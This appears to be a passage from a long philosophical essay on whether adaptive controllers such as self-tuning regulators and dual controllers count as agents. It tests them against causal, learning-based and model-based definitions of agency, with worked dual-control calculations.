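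Two tests identify the agent's goal and its decision by cutting causal links. The first cuts the links from a candidate goal to its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting its rule to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no effects in the diagram, so there is no link to cut, and the mouse still adjusts its rule when someone moves the cheese. The second test cuts the links from the choice to its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, it would have no reason to adjust its rule when someone moved the cheese. If the rule still changed, something else would have to explain the change. A *terminal edge* is a response that persists when the experimenter cuts off the candidate goal's effects but disappears when the choice's effects are cut off. The algorithm labels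 the variable at the start of a terminal edge a *utility*, meaning something the agent values for its own sake, and the variable at the end a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents respond in the best possible way to any change in the mechanisms, which implies that they somehow know about it.
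- If two rules are equally good, an agent always picks between them by the same fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have incoming terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

When the assumptions fail, the algorithm can give wrong results. For example, it treats a robot and a person who share a single goal as one agent.

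The theorem assumes a world made up of ideal decision-makers and ordinary mechanisms, and shows that experiments can tell them apart. A self-tuning regulator is not an ideal decision-maker, because it ignores its own uncertainty when it chooses an input. The theorem therefore adds little to the case for calling it an agent, which rests on the plausibility of the informal definition.

### Reversing the actuator

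The simplest way to apply the definition to a controller is Ashby's. Somebody reverses the actuator while the machine is running, so that every command has the opposite of its usual effect. The machine passes if it changes its control law in a way that brings the plant back to the reference. Kenton and colleagues apply this test to a thermostat. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater started to cool the room, so they conclude that it is not an agent. They add that the thermostat and its designers together would be one, so the answer depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. In the comments on *Discovering Agents*, a blog post that introduced the paper, co-author Tom Everitt suggested the name "proper agents" for systems that adapt without being redesigned by people or reshaped by evolution, which is the kind of adaptation Ashby's test requires.

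The gain-scheduled autopilot fails this test. As the roll steepens, the airspeed may change and the table may supply different gains, but every gain in the table has the same sign, so switching between them never reverses the direction of the correction. The relay auto-tuner also fails, as it did on the tank whose valve worked backwards.

The self-tuning regulator meets this condition, though the tank's level can swing widely before it recovers. Suppose the valve is working normally, so that b = 1, and the regulator's estimate of b is correct, with uncertainty P = 0.5. There is no noise, old data are not discounted, and the level is 1 unit too high when the valve reverses. The next two inputs take the deviation to 2 and then to 8, while the estimate falls to 0.33 and then to −0.90. Now that the estimate has the right sign, the deviation goes to −0.91 and then to 0.03. A regulator more confident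 in its old estimate, with P = 0.01, would also recover, but only after the level had gone from 23 units too high to 35 too low, by which time a real tank would probably have overflowed or run dry.

The dual controller also passes, unless its designers gave a reversed valve a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. The recurrent network is harder to judge. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with frozen weights is in general not an agent, because it no longer adapts. But if training included valves that reversed partway through a run, the network can record the reversal in its memory and then respond to the same error with the opposite input.

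A gentler version of the test halves the actuator's strength and leaves its sign alone.

| Machine | Actuator reversed | Actuator at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Same law; drives the room further off | Same law; runs the furnace longer |
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | Same table; drives the plane further over | Same table; corrects more weakly |
| Relay auto-tuner | Same gains; a new test finds no oscillation | Doubles its gains, but only after a new test |
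| Self-tuning regulator | Reverses its law after an excursion | Re-estimates and doubles its inputs |
| Dual controller | Reverses its law, and may probe first | Re-estimates, and may probe first |
| Recurrent network with frozen weights | Recovers if training prepared it for reversals | Compensates if training prepared it for weak actuators |

A system doesn't pass the test just by succeeding. The thermostat may keep the room warm with the furnace at half strength, and a cruise control with fixed settings nearly keeps its speed with a worn engine, but neither changes its control law to do so. The homeostat wouldn't change its control law either if its actions had half their usual effect, as long as its magnets stayed away from the 45° limit.

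The machines that meet the causal definition of an agent are roughly the ones engineers call adaptive. If "policy" is replaced with "control law", and "how actions affect the world" with "how the plant responds", the definition is nearly the same as Drenick and Shahbender's definition of a system that monitors and improves its own performance. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal definition and attribute some agency to a robotic gripper, partly because it updates the parameters of its grasp after successes and failures. By the same standard, thousands of dialysis machines contained small agents in the 1980s. The definition implies only that what a dialysis machine does depends on what its actions bring about, not that the machine is conscious or that its goal is its own.

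### The level or the reading

If the self-tuning regulator is an agent, we can ask what its goal is. Kenton and colleagues don't work through this case, so the analysis below applies their rules but isn't one of their results.

Suppose the diagram contains the input to the valve, the true level in the tank, and the error that the regulator calculates from its gauge. The input affects the level, and the level affects the measured error. The regulator changes its control law if the valve starts to work backwards or if somebody rewires the gauge to read low when the tank is full, because either change reverses the input's effect on the reading.

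If the link from the level to the gauge is cut, the regulator can no longer detect what the valve does, so its control law stops responding to changes in the valve. The true level is therefore only a means. The measured error has nothing downstream of it in this diagram, so the law still responds to changes in the gauge, and the algorithm should label the measured error as the utility. This fits how the machine behaves, since a regulator whose gauge reads 10 cm too high will hold the tank 10 cm too low for as long as it runs. It also fits Powers's view that a control system controls its input.

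Under the other test, the regulator ought to stop adjusting its law to the gauge if the valve no longer affects the tank. But a real regulator keeps estimating the valve's effect. Noise makes the estimate drift around near zero, so the law will still change if somebody fits a noisier gauge. On a strict reading, the algorithm would then delete the terminal edge and find no decision in the machine. An engineer could restore the edge by making the regulator return to a standard law whenever its inputs have no measurable effect. The two versions behave identically whenever the valve works, so it would be odd if agency depended on this detail. The strict test seems too rigid about what the regulator does when the valve has no effect.

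Which variable is labelled the utility also depends on what the modeller includes. If the diagram omits the gauge, the true level becomes the utility. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a utility as a function of the ordinary variables, not as a separate variable. They imagine two agents, one wanting as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other as few. Both care about the same number, so separate utility variables would be linked by logic, not by cause and effect. Similarly, two regulators with different references can read the same gauge and score the reading differently.

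A machine can keep steady something quite different from what its builder intended. Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, put a two-unit homeostat on wheels and made the level of illumination an essential variable, so that the robot would stay near a lamp. It chose new random settings whenever the light became too dim or a motor stuck at its limit. In one arrangement that lasted the required minute, the robot circled the lamp in reverse, once every 6.7 seconds. In many others, it spun on the spot. Spinning is not a failure by the causal test, because it keeps everything that could trigger new settings within bounds.

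In a more successful case, Di Paolo simulated robots that approached lights and whose artificial neurons changed their connections only when their own activity was too high or too low. When he swapped a robot's left and right sensors, its neurons became unstable and their connections changed, and eventually it approached lights again. Reaching the light was never one of its essential variables. But Di Paolo had used artificial evolution to select robots that both approached lights and kept their neurons steady, which is presumably why the robot started approaching lights again as its neurons became steady.

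### Trial and error without a model

The homeostat passes the reversal test, but it contains no record of what its connections do. When a setting fails, it switches to the next one in a random list. Many people would hesitate to call it an agent.

Ashby acknowledged several weaknesses in the method. The homeostat does nothing until a magnet is far off centre, so it cannot avoid a sudden disaster. If entering a harmless-looking state released a spring that dragged the magnets away, the machine would do nothing to avoid that state. When it adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first. It can also abandon good settings if the delay between trials is too short, or let damage build up if the delay is too long. Ashby replied that animals often fail in similar ways, and mentioned a pike that kept colliding with a glass plate while chasing minnows.

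Blind search also becomes impractical as a system grows. If twenty connections must all have the right sign, and a partly correct set works no better than a wrong one, random search takes about a million trials on average, or 36 days at three seconds per trial.

One reply is that adaptation comes in degrees. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, how wide a range of environmental changes it can handle, and how many different goals it can take on. They also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. The homeostat would then be an agent that adapts by experience, slowly and within a narrow range.

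Miehling and colleagues have a stricter requirement, that a system represent how its actions relate to outcomes and adapt when that relationship changes. The self-tuning regulator meets this requirement with its estimate of b, but the homeostat seems not to. The two replies may be connected, since *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports a proof by Richens and Everitt that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of the world.

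The objection seems to me to confuse why the homeostat tried a particular setting with why it kept it. The random list explains the first, and the setting's effect on the magnets explains the second. So the jump to a new setting is not goal-directed, but the behaviour that persists afterwards is. Perry, who tied purpose to learning by trial, might even have preferred the homeostat to the self-tuning regulator.

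Still, the test cannot distinguish the two machines, because it detects only that the control law changed, not how. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a broader criticism, grouping Kenton and colleagues with those who model agents from outside and arguing that predicting behaviour does not explain the mechanism that starts an act. This is a little unfair to Kenton and colleagues, because their method uses experimental interventions, which do reveal causes. But the interventions show only that the control law depends on the plant, not whether an estimate or a random list connects the two.

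### Changes that somebody foresaw

The gain-scheduled autopilot fails when somebody crosses its aileron wires. But engineers could add a sensor that detects crossed wires and a row of gains with the opposite sign. The autopilot would then recover at once, much faster than a self-tuning regulator, and engineers could do the same for every other fault they thought of. It is hard to believe that adding a row to a table turns a machine into an agent.

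A defender of the causal view can answer that an ordinary gain schedule responds to airspeed, not to the ailerons' effect. The autopilot lowers its gains at high airspeed, where the ailerons have more effect. A falsely high airspeed reading makes it lower them even though the ailerons work as before. If ice damages an aileron at constant airspeed, the autopilot leaves its gains unchanged. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would reveal this if airspeed is in the diagram, because the experimenter would hold airspeed fixed while changing the ailerons. If the modeller leaves airspeed out, the autopilot appears to adapt to the ailerons' effect.

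This answer is weaker against the sensor that detects crossed wires, because that sensor measures what changed. An agent has to learn of a change somehow, and Kenton and colleagues assume that it does. We can easily tell a person about a change, but it is unclear what counts as telling a machine. Pressing a button marked "reversed" might inform the autopilot of the change, or it might just operate the autopilot.

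The remaining difference is the range of changes each system can handle. The schedule's table covers only the cases in its rows, whereas the regulator can handle any value of b, including values that nobody considered. But engineers still had to foresee that the tank would respond in proportion to the input. If the valve began to act only after a long delay, and the regulator's model didn't allow for delays, its estimates could be badly wrong. The regulator can therefore adapt to more changes than the schedule can, but the difference is one of degree. This fits the view that agency comes in degrees better than the view that it has a sharp beginning.

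### Whether the test admits too much

Any object can pass for a rational agent if we can choose its utility freely. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if a rock's utility is the same whatever happens, then whatever the rock does is optimal. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour is rational for some utility and differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This definition excludes the rock and the thermostat. It may include the homeostat if the homeostat's utility is 1 when the magnets stay within 45° and 0 otherwise, since any setting that works is then as good as any other.

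A harder problem is deciding what counts as a change of policy. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices, including which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. If any change of output counts, a thermostat adapts whenever it switches the furnace on. If the policy includes everything that determines the output, even a self-tuning regulator never adapts, because one fixed set of equations computes each control signal from its whole history of measurements.

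Ashby wrote that his own machine, the homeostat, follows a single permanent pattern when all its variables are taken together, just as an ordinary stable system does. It looks different only to an observer who watches the magnets and leaves out the switches. By the same reasoning, if frozen weights mean that the recurrent network does not adapt, then the self-tuning regulator does not adapt either, because its update equations are also frozen.

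In the comments on *Discovering Agents*, the researcher Ryan Carey wrote that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into events and mechanisms. But a physical system isn't already divided this way, and it is unclear to Carey whether a spinal reflex, for instance, counts as a policy. Everitt replied that repetition supplies a natural division. When a gambler plays a row of slot machines many times, the choice of machine and the payout in each round are events. The gambler's way of picking is a mechanism because it carries over from one round to the next and changes only through learning. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objected that people can change their policy after a single event, so the division is not always clear.

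For controllers, Everitt's suggestion gives fairly sensible results. The regulator's estimates, the dual controller's probability distribution and the network's memory all carry over from one sampling step to the next and alter how the machine responds to a given error. A thermostat carries over little more than whether the furnace is on.

However, this view also counts some very simple machines as agents. Most industrial controllers keep a running sum of past errors and add a multiple of it to their output, a feature called *integral action*. Suppose the textbook cruise control has this feature and is set to 65 mph on level ground. The sum grows until the throttle is at 6.5 degrees and the error is zero. If the engine then loses half its power, the sum grows again until the throttle is at 13 degrees. Zero error now goes with a different throttle angle because the throttle's effect has changed.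 That looks like the kind of policy change the view requires, yet engineers regard integral action as ordinary fixed feedback.

Requiring a system to adapt to a reversed actuator excludes this controller, because the sum would then grow in the wrong direction and make the error worse. The controller does adapt to a weak engine, though, while the relay auto-tuner needs a new test to do even that. Where agency begins on this view therefore depends on which changes a system must adapt to, and the definition doesn't specify them.

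## The view that agency begins when a system acts in order to learn

Suppose a controller has to point an antenna at a transmitter but can measure only the strength of the signal. The strength indicates how far off target the antenna is, but not whether the transmitter is to the left or the right. In *Dual Control Revisited*, Rantzer gives this as a case where the controller should turn the antenna to find out which side the transmitter is on, even if this worsens short-term performance.

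On a stricter view than the causal one, agency begins when a system acts in order to learn. A self-tuning regulator doesn't do this; it learns only from whatever its inputs happen to reveal. The causal view still counts it as an agent because it revises its control law when its actions start to have different effects.

The argument for this view is that acting in order to learn is a means to an end. A dual controller takes actions that worsen its performance now because the information they produce can improve it later, much as a driver pulls over to read a map. There would be no reason to take those actions if the information were useless.

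This argument goes further than control theorists have. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), Feldbaum compared control problems with communication problems, and later control theorists have mostly asked when probing is worthwhile, not whether it makes a controller an agent. Researchers in active inference, a theory of behaviour discussed below, come closer to the argument because they describe agents whose objective itself rewards gaining information. The mathematics of dual control is well established, but the step from probing to agency is a philosophical extrapolation.

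### Planning with beliefs

A dual controller plans with a probability distribution called its *belief state*, which Åström calls the hyperstate. For the tank with the mystery valve, three numbers are enough to describe it: the level, the estimate of the valve's effect b, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

The controller then works backwards from the last step. Let V_n(x) be the lowest expected total cost when n steps remain and the belief state is x. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

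V_n(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + E[V_{n−1}(x′)] }.

Here c(x, u) is the expected cost of the input u at the present step, and x′ is the belief state after the next measurement. The controller can't predict that measurement exactly, but it can calculate the probability of each result and take the weighted average, written E. The cost is zero when no steps are left. From this the controller can work out the best input for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on.

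To probe, a controller has to take into account that it will learn from future measurements. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) distinguishes controllers that use only past measurements from controllers that also anticipate future ones. A controller could plan a hundred steps ahead, account fully for its uncertainty, and replan after every measurement, and still assign no value to the information an input would provide if each plan assumed that no more measurements were coming.

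Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, surveys the many approximate methods that engineers use because the Bellman equation is so hard to solve.

### Caution and the turn-off phenomenon

Caution, the tendency to act more gently under uncertainty, follows from a short calculation if the controller looks only one step ahead. Suppose that the tank's controller wants the smallest expected squared deviation at the next step. If the present deviation is y, the estimate of b is b̂ and its variance is P, an input u gives an expected squared deviation of

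(y + b̂u)² + Pu²,

plus a constant for the noise. The second term is the price of acting through a valve whose effect is uncertain, and it grows with the size of the input. The best choice is

u = −b̂y / (b̂² + P).

With y = 1, b̂ = 0.5 and P = 1, this *cautious* controller applies −0.4, while the self-tuning regulator applies −2. When the estimate is precise, the two rules give almost the same input.

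However, caution can prevent learning. If b̂ is only 0.1, the cautious input shrinks to about −0.1. With unit noise, an input that small lowers the variance of the estimate only from 1 to about 0.99. If the valve is also drifting, its effect may become more uncertain with each step, which makes the next input even smaller. Engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, concludes that cautious control is unsuitable for most plants whose parameters change over time, and calls any learning by a cautious controller "accidental".

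Each of these tiny inputs is the best one for the next step, but the controller optimizes only one step ahead. Åström calculated the optimal inputs for longer horizons and found that they stay close to the cautious ones when the deviation is large. When the deviation is moderate and the estimate is poor, the optimal inputs are larger than both the cautious inputs and those of a self-tuning regulator. In the simulation where the dual controller started probing before the gain changed sign, it also jumped between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero.

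Ritschel lists several simpler ways to prevent turn-off, including a minimum size for the input, a limit on the uncertainty, an extra term in the objective function that penalises uncertainty, and an added test signal. With a minimum input size or a constant test signal, the controller disturbs the plant without calculating whether the information is worth the disturbance.

### A two-step example

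In a simpler plant, caution plays no part and probing can be worked out exactly. The plant is

y = θu + e,

where u is the input, y is the measurement, e is random noise with variance 1, and θ is an unknown constant. The controller's initial belief is that θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance P. At each of two steps it incurs a loss of (u − θ)², so the ideal input is θ itself. The controller never observes this loss, since otherwise it could learn about θ from the loss as well as from y.

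If the controller applies zero, the measurement is pure noise and reveals nothing. A larger input magnifies θ's contribution without magnifying the noise. After an input u, the variance of the controller's belief falls to

P′ = P / (1 + Pu²).

At the second step there is no future left to prepare for, so the controller should apply its best estimate of θ. Its expected loss is then the variance that remains, P′. At the first step its best estimate is zero, so an input u has an expected loss of u² + P. The expected total is therefore

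u² + P + P / (1 + Pu²).

Under certainty equivalence, the controller applies zero, learns nothing, applies zero again, and pays 2P in total. To find the best first input, set the derivative with respect to u² to zero:

1 − P² / (1 + Pu²)² = 0.

So 1 + Pu² = P, which gives

u² = (P − 1) / P.

This has a solution only if P is at least 1. If P is smaller, any probe costs more than it saves, and the best first input is zero. Whenever P exceeds 1, the best probe leaves a variance of exactly 1, and the total cost is P + 2 − 1/P. With P = 4, the possibilities include these:

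| First input | Expected loss, step 1 | Expected loss, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certainty equivalence) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.87 or −0.87 (optimal) | 4.75 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 2 or −2 | 8 | 0.24 | 8.24 |

The optimal controller accepts an extra loss of 0.75 at the first step and reduces its loss at the second by 3. The probe can be positive or negative, because both are equally informative and equally far from the best estimate. An input of 2 reveals more, but it adds so much loss that the controller would do better to learn nothing.

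Wang, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, study nearly the same problem, with a loss that differs only by a sign and an added θ² term. They point out that the quantity to minimise has two parts, one favouring staying close to the current best guess and the other favouring a large input. They could solve the equation exactly for only two steps, even for such a simple plant.

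A certainty-equivalent controller sometimes learns by accident. If the initial estimate is 0.5 instead of zero, it applies an input of 0.5, which halves the variance, and its total cost is 6. The optimal first input is about 1.06, which gives a total cost of about 5.04. But if the initial estimate is exactly zero, the certainty-equivalent controller never recovers, however many steps there are. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* reports a proof that, in related problems, this can happen even from less special starting points, because the estimates have a positive probability of settling at a wrong value where the controller's inputs are uninformative.

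Probing is more worthwhile when more steps remain. Over ten steps with P = 4, the certainty-equivalent controller has a total loss of 40. A controller that starts with a probe of about 1.66 and then keeps applying its new estimate has a total loss of only 9.75, even if it ignores all later measurements. Having ten steps also lowers the uncertainty P above which a probe is worthwhile, from 1 to 1/3. Wang's *A Study of Regret Minimization for Static Scalar Nonlinear Systems* gives a theorem that, in a similar static problem with random exploration, the best strategy is to explore only at the first step or not at all. Early exploration is better because every later step benefits from what it reveals.

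This example is a good reason to call probing instrumental. The controller reduces its uncertainty only because this lowers a later loss, not because the loss rewards knowledge itself. The first input has no immediate benefit, so the optimal controller wouldn't choose it if there were no second step. If an off-switch might cancel the second step, the information would be worth less and the best probe would be smaller.

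Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulations suggest that such cases may be uncommon, at least over short horizons. They simulated seven versions of a two-step problem with an unknown gain. In one version, the initial estimate of the gain was zero. Certainty equivalence and three other methods applied no input at the first step, so they learned nothing about the gain, and their average loss was 24.1. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, which anticipates future measurements, applied an input of 2.40 and had an average loss of 18.7. The best possible first input was 1.67, with a loss of 17.6. In the other six versions, a simpler method that didn't anticipate measurements did slightly better than theirs, which suggests that a controller often learns enough from inputs that weren't chosen for learning.

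### When certainty equivalence is optimal

In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem about when a controller can safely ignore the value of information. It covers plants with known linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the controller must estimate the plant's state from imperfect measurements. As restated in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022), the theorem is that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect. Having no such effect means that past inputs do not affect the variance of the estimation error.

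The "if" part is intuitive. If the controller's actions don't affect how accurately it can estimate the state, it can't gain anything by probing. The standard example is a plant with linear dynamics, linear measurements and Gaussian noise. An autopilot steering a ship with known dynamics, using position readings of constant accuracy, is roughly such a case, since steering doesn't make the readings more accurate.

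Derpich and Yüksel found an error in Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof of the "only if" part. If inputs affect future uncertainty, certainty equivalence can be optimal only if its input also minimises that uncertainty. Bar-Shalom and Tse thought that this couldn't hold for every choice of cost weights, because changing the weights changes the certainty-equivalent input but not the input that minimises uncertainty. But when the best estimate of the state is zero, the certainty-equivalent input is zero whatever the weights are.

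The counterexample is a plant whose first measurement gives no information and whose second shows only whether the state is positive or negative. The initial estimate is zero, so a certainty-equivalent controller applies an input of zero. This is also the most informative input, because it leaves the two signs equally likely, and learning the sign removes about 64% of the variance on average. A large positive input would make a positive sign almost certain, so the measurement would add almost no information. The control therefore has a dual effect, since it changes how much the controller learns as well as the state, yet certainty equivalence is optimal.

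They also replaced the old condition with a weaker one. Roughly, inputs must not affect future uncertainty as long as the control law belongs to some set that includes the optimal and certainty-equivalent laws. In their example, a sensor is perfectly accurate while the state stays within certain limits and noisy beyond them. An extreme input could push the state past the limits, but the optimal controller never does this, so it can ignore the possibility.

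In the counterexample's plant, the input with the lowest loss is also the most informative, so a controller that chooses inputs partly to learn behaves the same as one that doesn't. An observer couldn't tell from the inputs whether the controller was acting in order to learn, which is this view's test for agency.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, return to the plant y = θu + e and ask what the future costs must be like for information to have no value. Suppose that the expected future cost is J(m, P), where m is the estimate of θ and P is its variance. If an input lowers the variance by η, the next estimate will scatter around m with a variance of exactly η. So information changes the expected future cost in two ways, by reducing P and by spreading out m. The two effects cancel for every possible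 input if and only if

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

This is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. If it holds and certainty equivalence is the best choice for the present step alone, then certainty equivalence is also the best choice overall.

One example is J = m² + λP. Reducing the variance P by η lowers J by λη, while the scatter in m raises it by η. Information is therefore worth having if λ is 2 and makes no difference if λ is 1, even though the input still affects how much the controller will know. If λ is 0.5, the controller does better without the information. This would never happen to a controller that calculated its future costs correctly, because it could always ignore what it had learned, but it might happen to one that relied on a poor approximation of those costs.

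The equation's condition is sufficient but not necessary for certainty equivalence to be optimal, as the two-step example shows. Its future cost is J = P, so information always has some value. But when P is below 1 and the estimate is zero, the best input is zero, because any probe would raise the immediate cost by more than it would lower the future cost. Whether a controller should probe therefore depends on the plant, the costs and how much the controller already knows, as well as on how well it can plan.

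### Curiosity in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action, developed largely in neuroscience, in which an agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*. A policy has lower expected free energy if it has higher *pragmatic value*, which measures how well the expected observations match the agent's preferences, or higher *epistemic value*, which measures how much information the agent expects to gain.

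Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that the second motive has no influence in a large class of simple models. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, explains the result and connects it to the theorem of Bar-Shalom and Tse. If the dynamics and measurements are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the epistemic value of one measurement of a single quantity is

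½ ln[(Σ + R) / R],

where Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. Actions that simply add to the state move the predicted value, which doesn't appear in the formula. Every action therefore has the same epistemic value, and the agent just pursues its preferences. Corva argues that this is certainty equivalence under another name.

In Corva's example, the agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and the variance of its prediction is 2 either way. If the noise variance is always 1, both actions have an epistemic value of ½ ln 3, or about 0.55 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the sensor instead gets worse away from the origin, so that the noise variance at position x is 1 + x², the noise variance is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2. The epistemic value of staying is still 0.55 nats, but that of moving falls to ½ ln(7/5), or about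 0.17 nats. The agent's actions now affect how much it will learn, so the control has a dual effect and the agent has a reason to stay at position 0 to gain more information.

This result has limits. Corva's agent uses an approximation that evaluates the noise at its expected position, and Corva leaves open whether exact inference would show a dual effect in the strict sense of Bar-Shalom and Tse. With two sensors, one can also tune the noise so that an action changes what the agent learns but not how much, which keeps the epistemic value constant despite the dual effect. The informative action in the main example is to stay put, which few observers would recognise as exploration.

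Corva describes restoring epistemic value and introducing a dual effect as the same act. This seems right about when information can affect a choice, but it omits a difference in why the information matters. In dual control, information is valuable only for the losses it prevents, whereas expected free energy includes information gain as a separate term.

In the two-step example, with P = 4 and an estimate of zero, a dual controller applies zero on its last step because more information can no longer reduce its loss. If the designers add a bonus to the objective, so that each nat of information about θ cancels one unit of loss, the controller applies 0.5 or −0.5 even on the last step. This adds 0.25 to the loss and yields about 0.35 nats that the controller will never use.

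A controller with an information bonus acts in order to learn. But information is an end for it, much as 65°F is for a thermostat, and it needs to look only one step ahead to pursue that end. An information bonus therefore supports the view less strongly than dual control does. Dual control looked like agency because the controller accepted worse performance at first for the sake of something later.

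### Goal-seekers that never probe

The main objection to the view comes from the theorems on certainty equivalence. If the plant in the two-step example were y = θ + e and everything else stayed the same, the measurement would no longer depend on the input. With P = 4, the variance would fall to 0.8 after the first measurement whatever the controller did. The best first input would be zero, and the total cost would be 4.8. The program that probed in the original plant would never probe in this one, although it would solve the same Bellman equation just as well.

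Probing can't be necessary for agency. If it were, the program would stop being an agent when an engineer connected it to the new plant. In the old plant, it would be an agent only while it was uncertain enough, so it might lose its agency by learning what it was probing to find out. A driver who knows the way is still trying to get somewhere, even though he doesn't stop to read a map.

A defender could reply that agency requires only a disposition to probe whenever probing would be useful. The program keeps this disposition in the new plant, just as the driver would look at a map if the road were closed. This version of the view is better, but it means we can no longer recognise agents by what they do. In the new plant, a certainty-equivalent controller applies the same inputs as the dual controller, so if only one of them is an agent, the difference must lie in how they would behave in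 other plants.

It also isn't clear why a disposition to seek information should matter so much more than other dispositions to use means to an end. Suppose a controller has a perfect model of the plant and overfills a tank in the morning so that it can meet heavy demand in the afternoon. It accepts a worse tank level now for a later benefit, but it gains no information by doing so. If the argument for the dual controller rests on means and ends, it applies equally well to this controller, and probing may simply be an especially noticeable kind of planning.

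Probing may also not be sufficient for agency. Åström notes that engineers can calculate the optimal control law in advance, so that the running controller only has to update its belief state and apply a fixed function to it. They could store this function as a table, which would list a control signal of 0.87 for an estimate of zero and a variance of 4 with two steps to go. The machine would then probe without calculating the value of anything, rather like a gain-scheduled autopilot that uses its own uncertainty in place of airspeed.

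The table weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. The entry is 0.87 rather than zero because an input of 0.87 leads to better knowledge and a lower loss at the second step. The behaviour therefore still occurs because of the outcome it tends to bring about, even though the engineers calculated the entry on their computer before the machine was running. Someone who thinks that an agent must work out the consequences of its actions for itself won't find this sufficient.

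A system gives good evidence of goal-directedness if it probes when the benefit of the information outweighs the drawbacks of getting it, and stops when it doesn't. Never probing is almost no evidence against goal-directedness unless probing would have been worthwhile.

### Verdicts on the six machines

| Machine | Does it act in order to learn? | Agent on this view? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No; it keeps no estimate that it could improve | No |
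| Gain-scheduled autopilot | No; it reads its flight conditions from instruments | No |
| Relay auto-tuner | It runs an experiment, but doesn't weigh the cost against the benefit | No; the operator or a preset rule decides when to learn |
| Self-tuning regulator | No; it learns from inputs that it chose for other reasons | No, even if engineers add a test signal |
| Dual controller | Yes, when it expects information to repay its cost | Yes, if it looks at least two steps ahead |
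| Recurrent network with frozen weights | Possibly, if its training rewarded the later benefits of learning | Depends on what training produced |

The relay auto-tuner is the hardest to classify. Its oscillation serves only to reveal how the plant responds, so the experiment is clearly meant for learning. But while the person who presses the button can judge whether the experiment is worth running, the tuner would run it on request even if it had finished an identical one a minute earlier or the plant were about to shut down for good.

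Whether the network acts in order to learn depends more on its training than on its frozen weights. Suppose its designers train it on the two-step example with P = 4 and many values of θ, and score it on the sum of both losses. The best possible network would start with an input of about 0.87 or −0.87, keep the result in its memory, and use it to choose the second input. If they scored each input only on its immediate loss, the best possible network would start with an input of zero.

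## The view that agency requires a model of the consequences of action

One appealing view is that a system pursues a goal only if it represents what its actions would lead to and uses that representation to choose between them. A driver who turns left to reach the station has some idea of where the road goes, but nothing in a thermostat represents the fact that furnaces warm rooms. On this view, a dual controller that looks up its probes in a table only carries out its engineers' plans.

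### The case for requiring a model

The outcome of an action can't cause the action, because it is still in the future when the system acts. A representation of the outcome can, because it exists beforehand. Past success can sometimes play the same causal role, as when Ashby's homeostat keeps a setting that has already brought its magnets back. However, past success explains only why a system repeats what worked, not why a driver takes an unfamiliar road to a new address.

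Mistakes provide another argument. When the self-tuning regulator started with an estimate that had the wrong sign for its valve, its first input tripled the deviation. The mistaken estimate explains this step much better than the idea that the machine was built to raise the level, which an observer might infer from that step alone.

Richard Ngo makes a similar point in *AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 report on the risks of advanced AI. Systems can try to achieve something without taking the best action, so Ngo thinks we have to look at how they work inside to find out what their goals are. The report lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed:

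- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence*: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
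- *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Each of the six traits is a matter of degree, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around congestion. The self-tuning regulator seems comparable to the navigator. It chooses the input with the best predicted result and revises its predictions when they fail, but it looks only one step ahead and never compares alternative plans. A dual controller does much better on planning and somewhat better on scale.

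### Feedback without planning

In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint instead describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, and which thereby steers the larger system around it towards a target in many different environments. A self-driving car may do this by simulating many plans and picking a good one, which Flint regards as a powerful special case. The search for a plan is itself a feedback loop, in which an optimiser adjusts a candidate until it works, and this loop runs inside the larger one between the car and the road.

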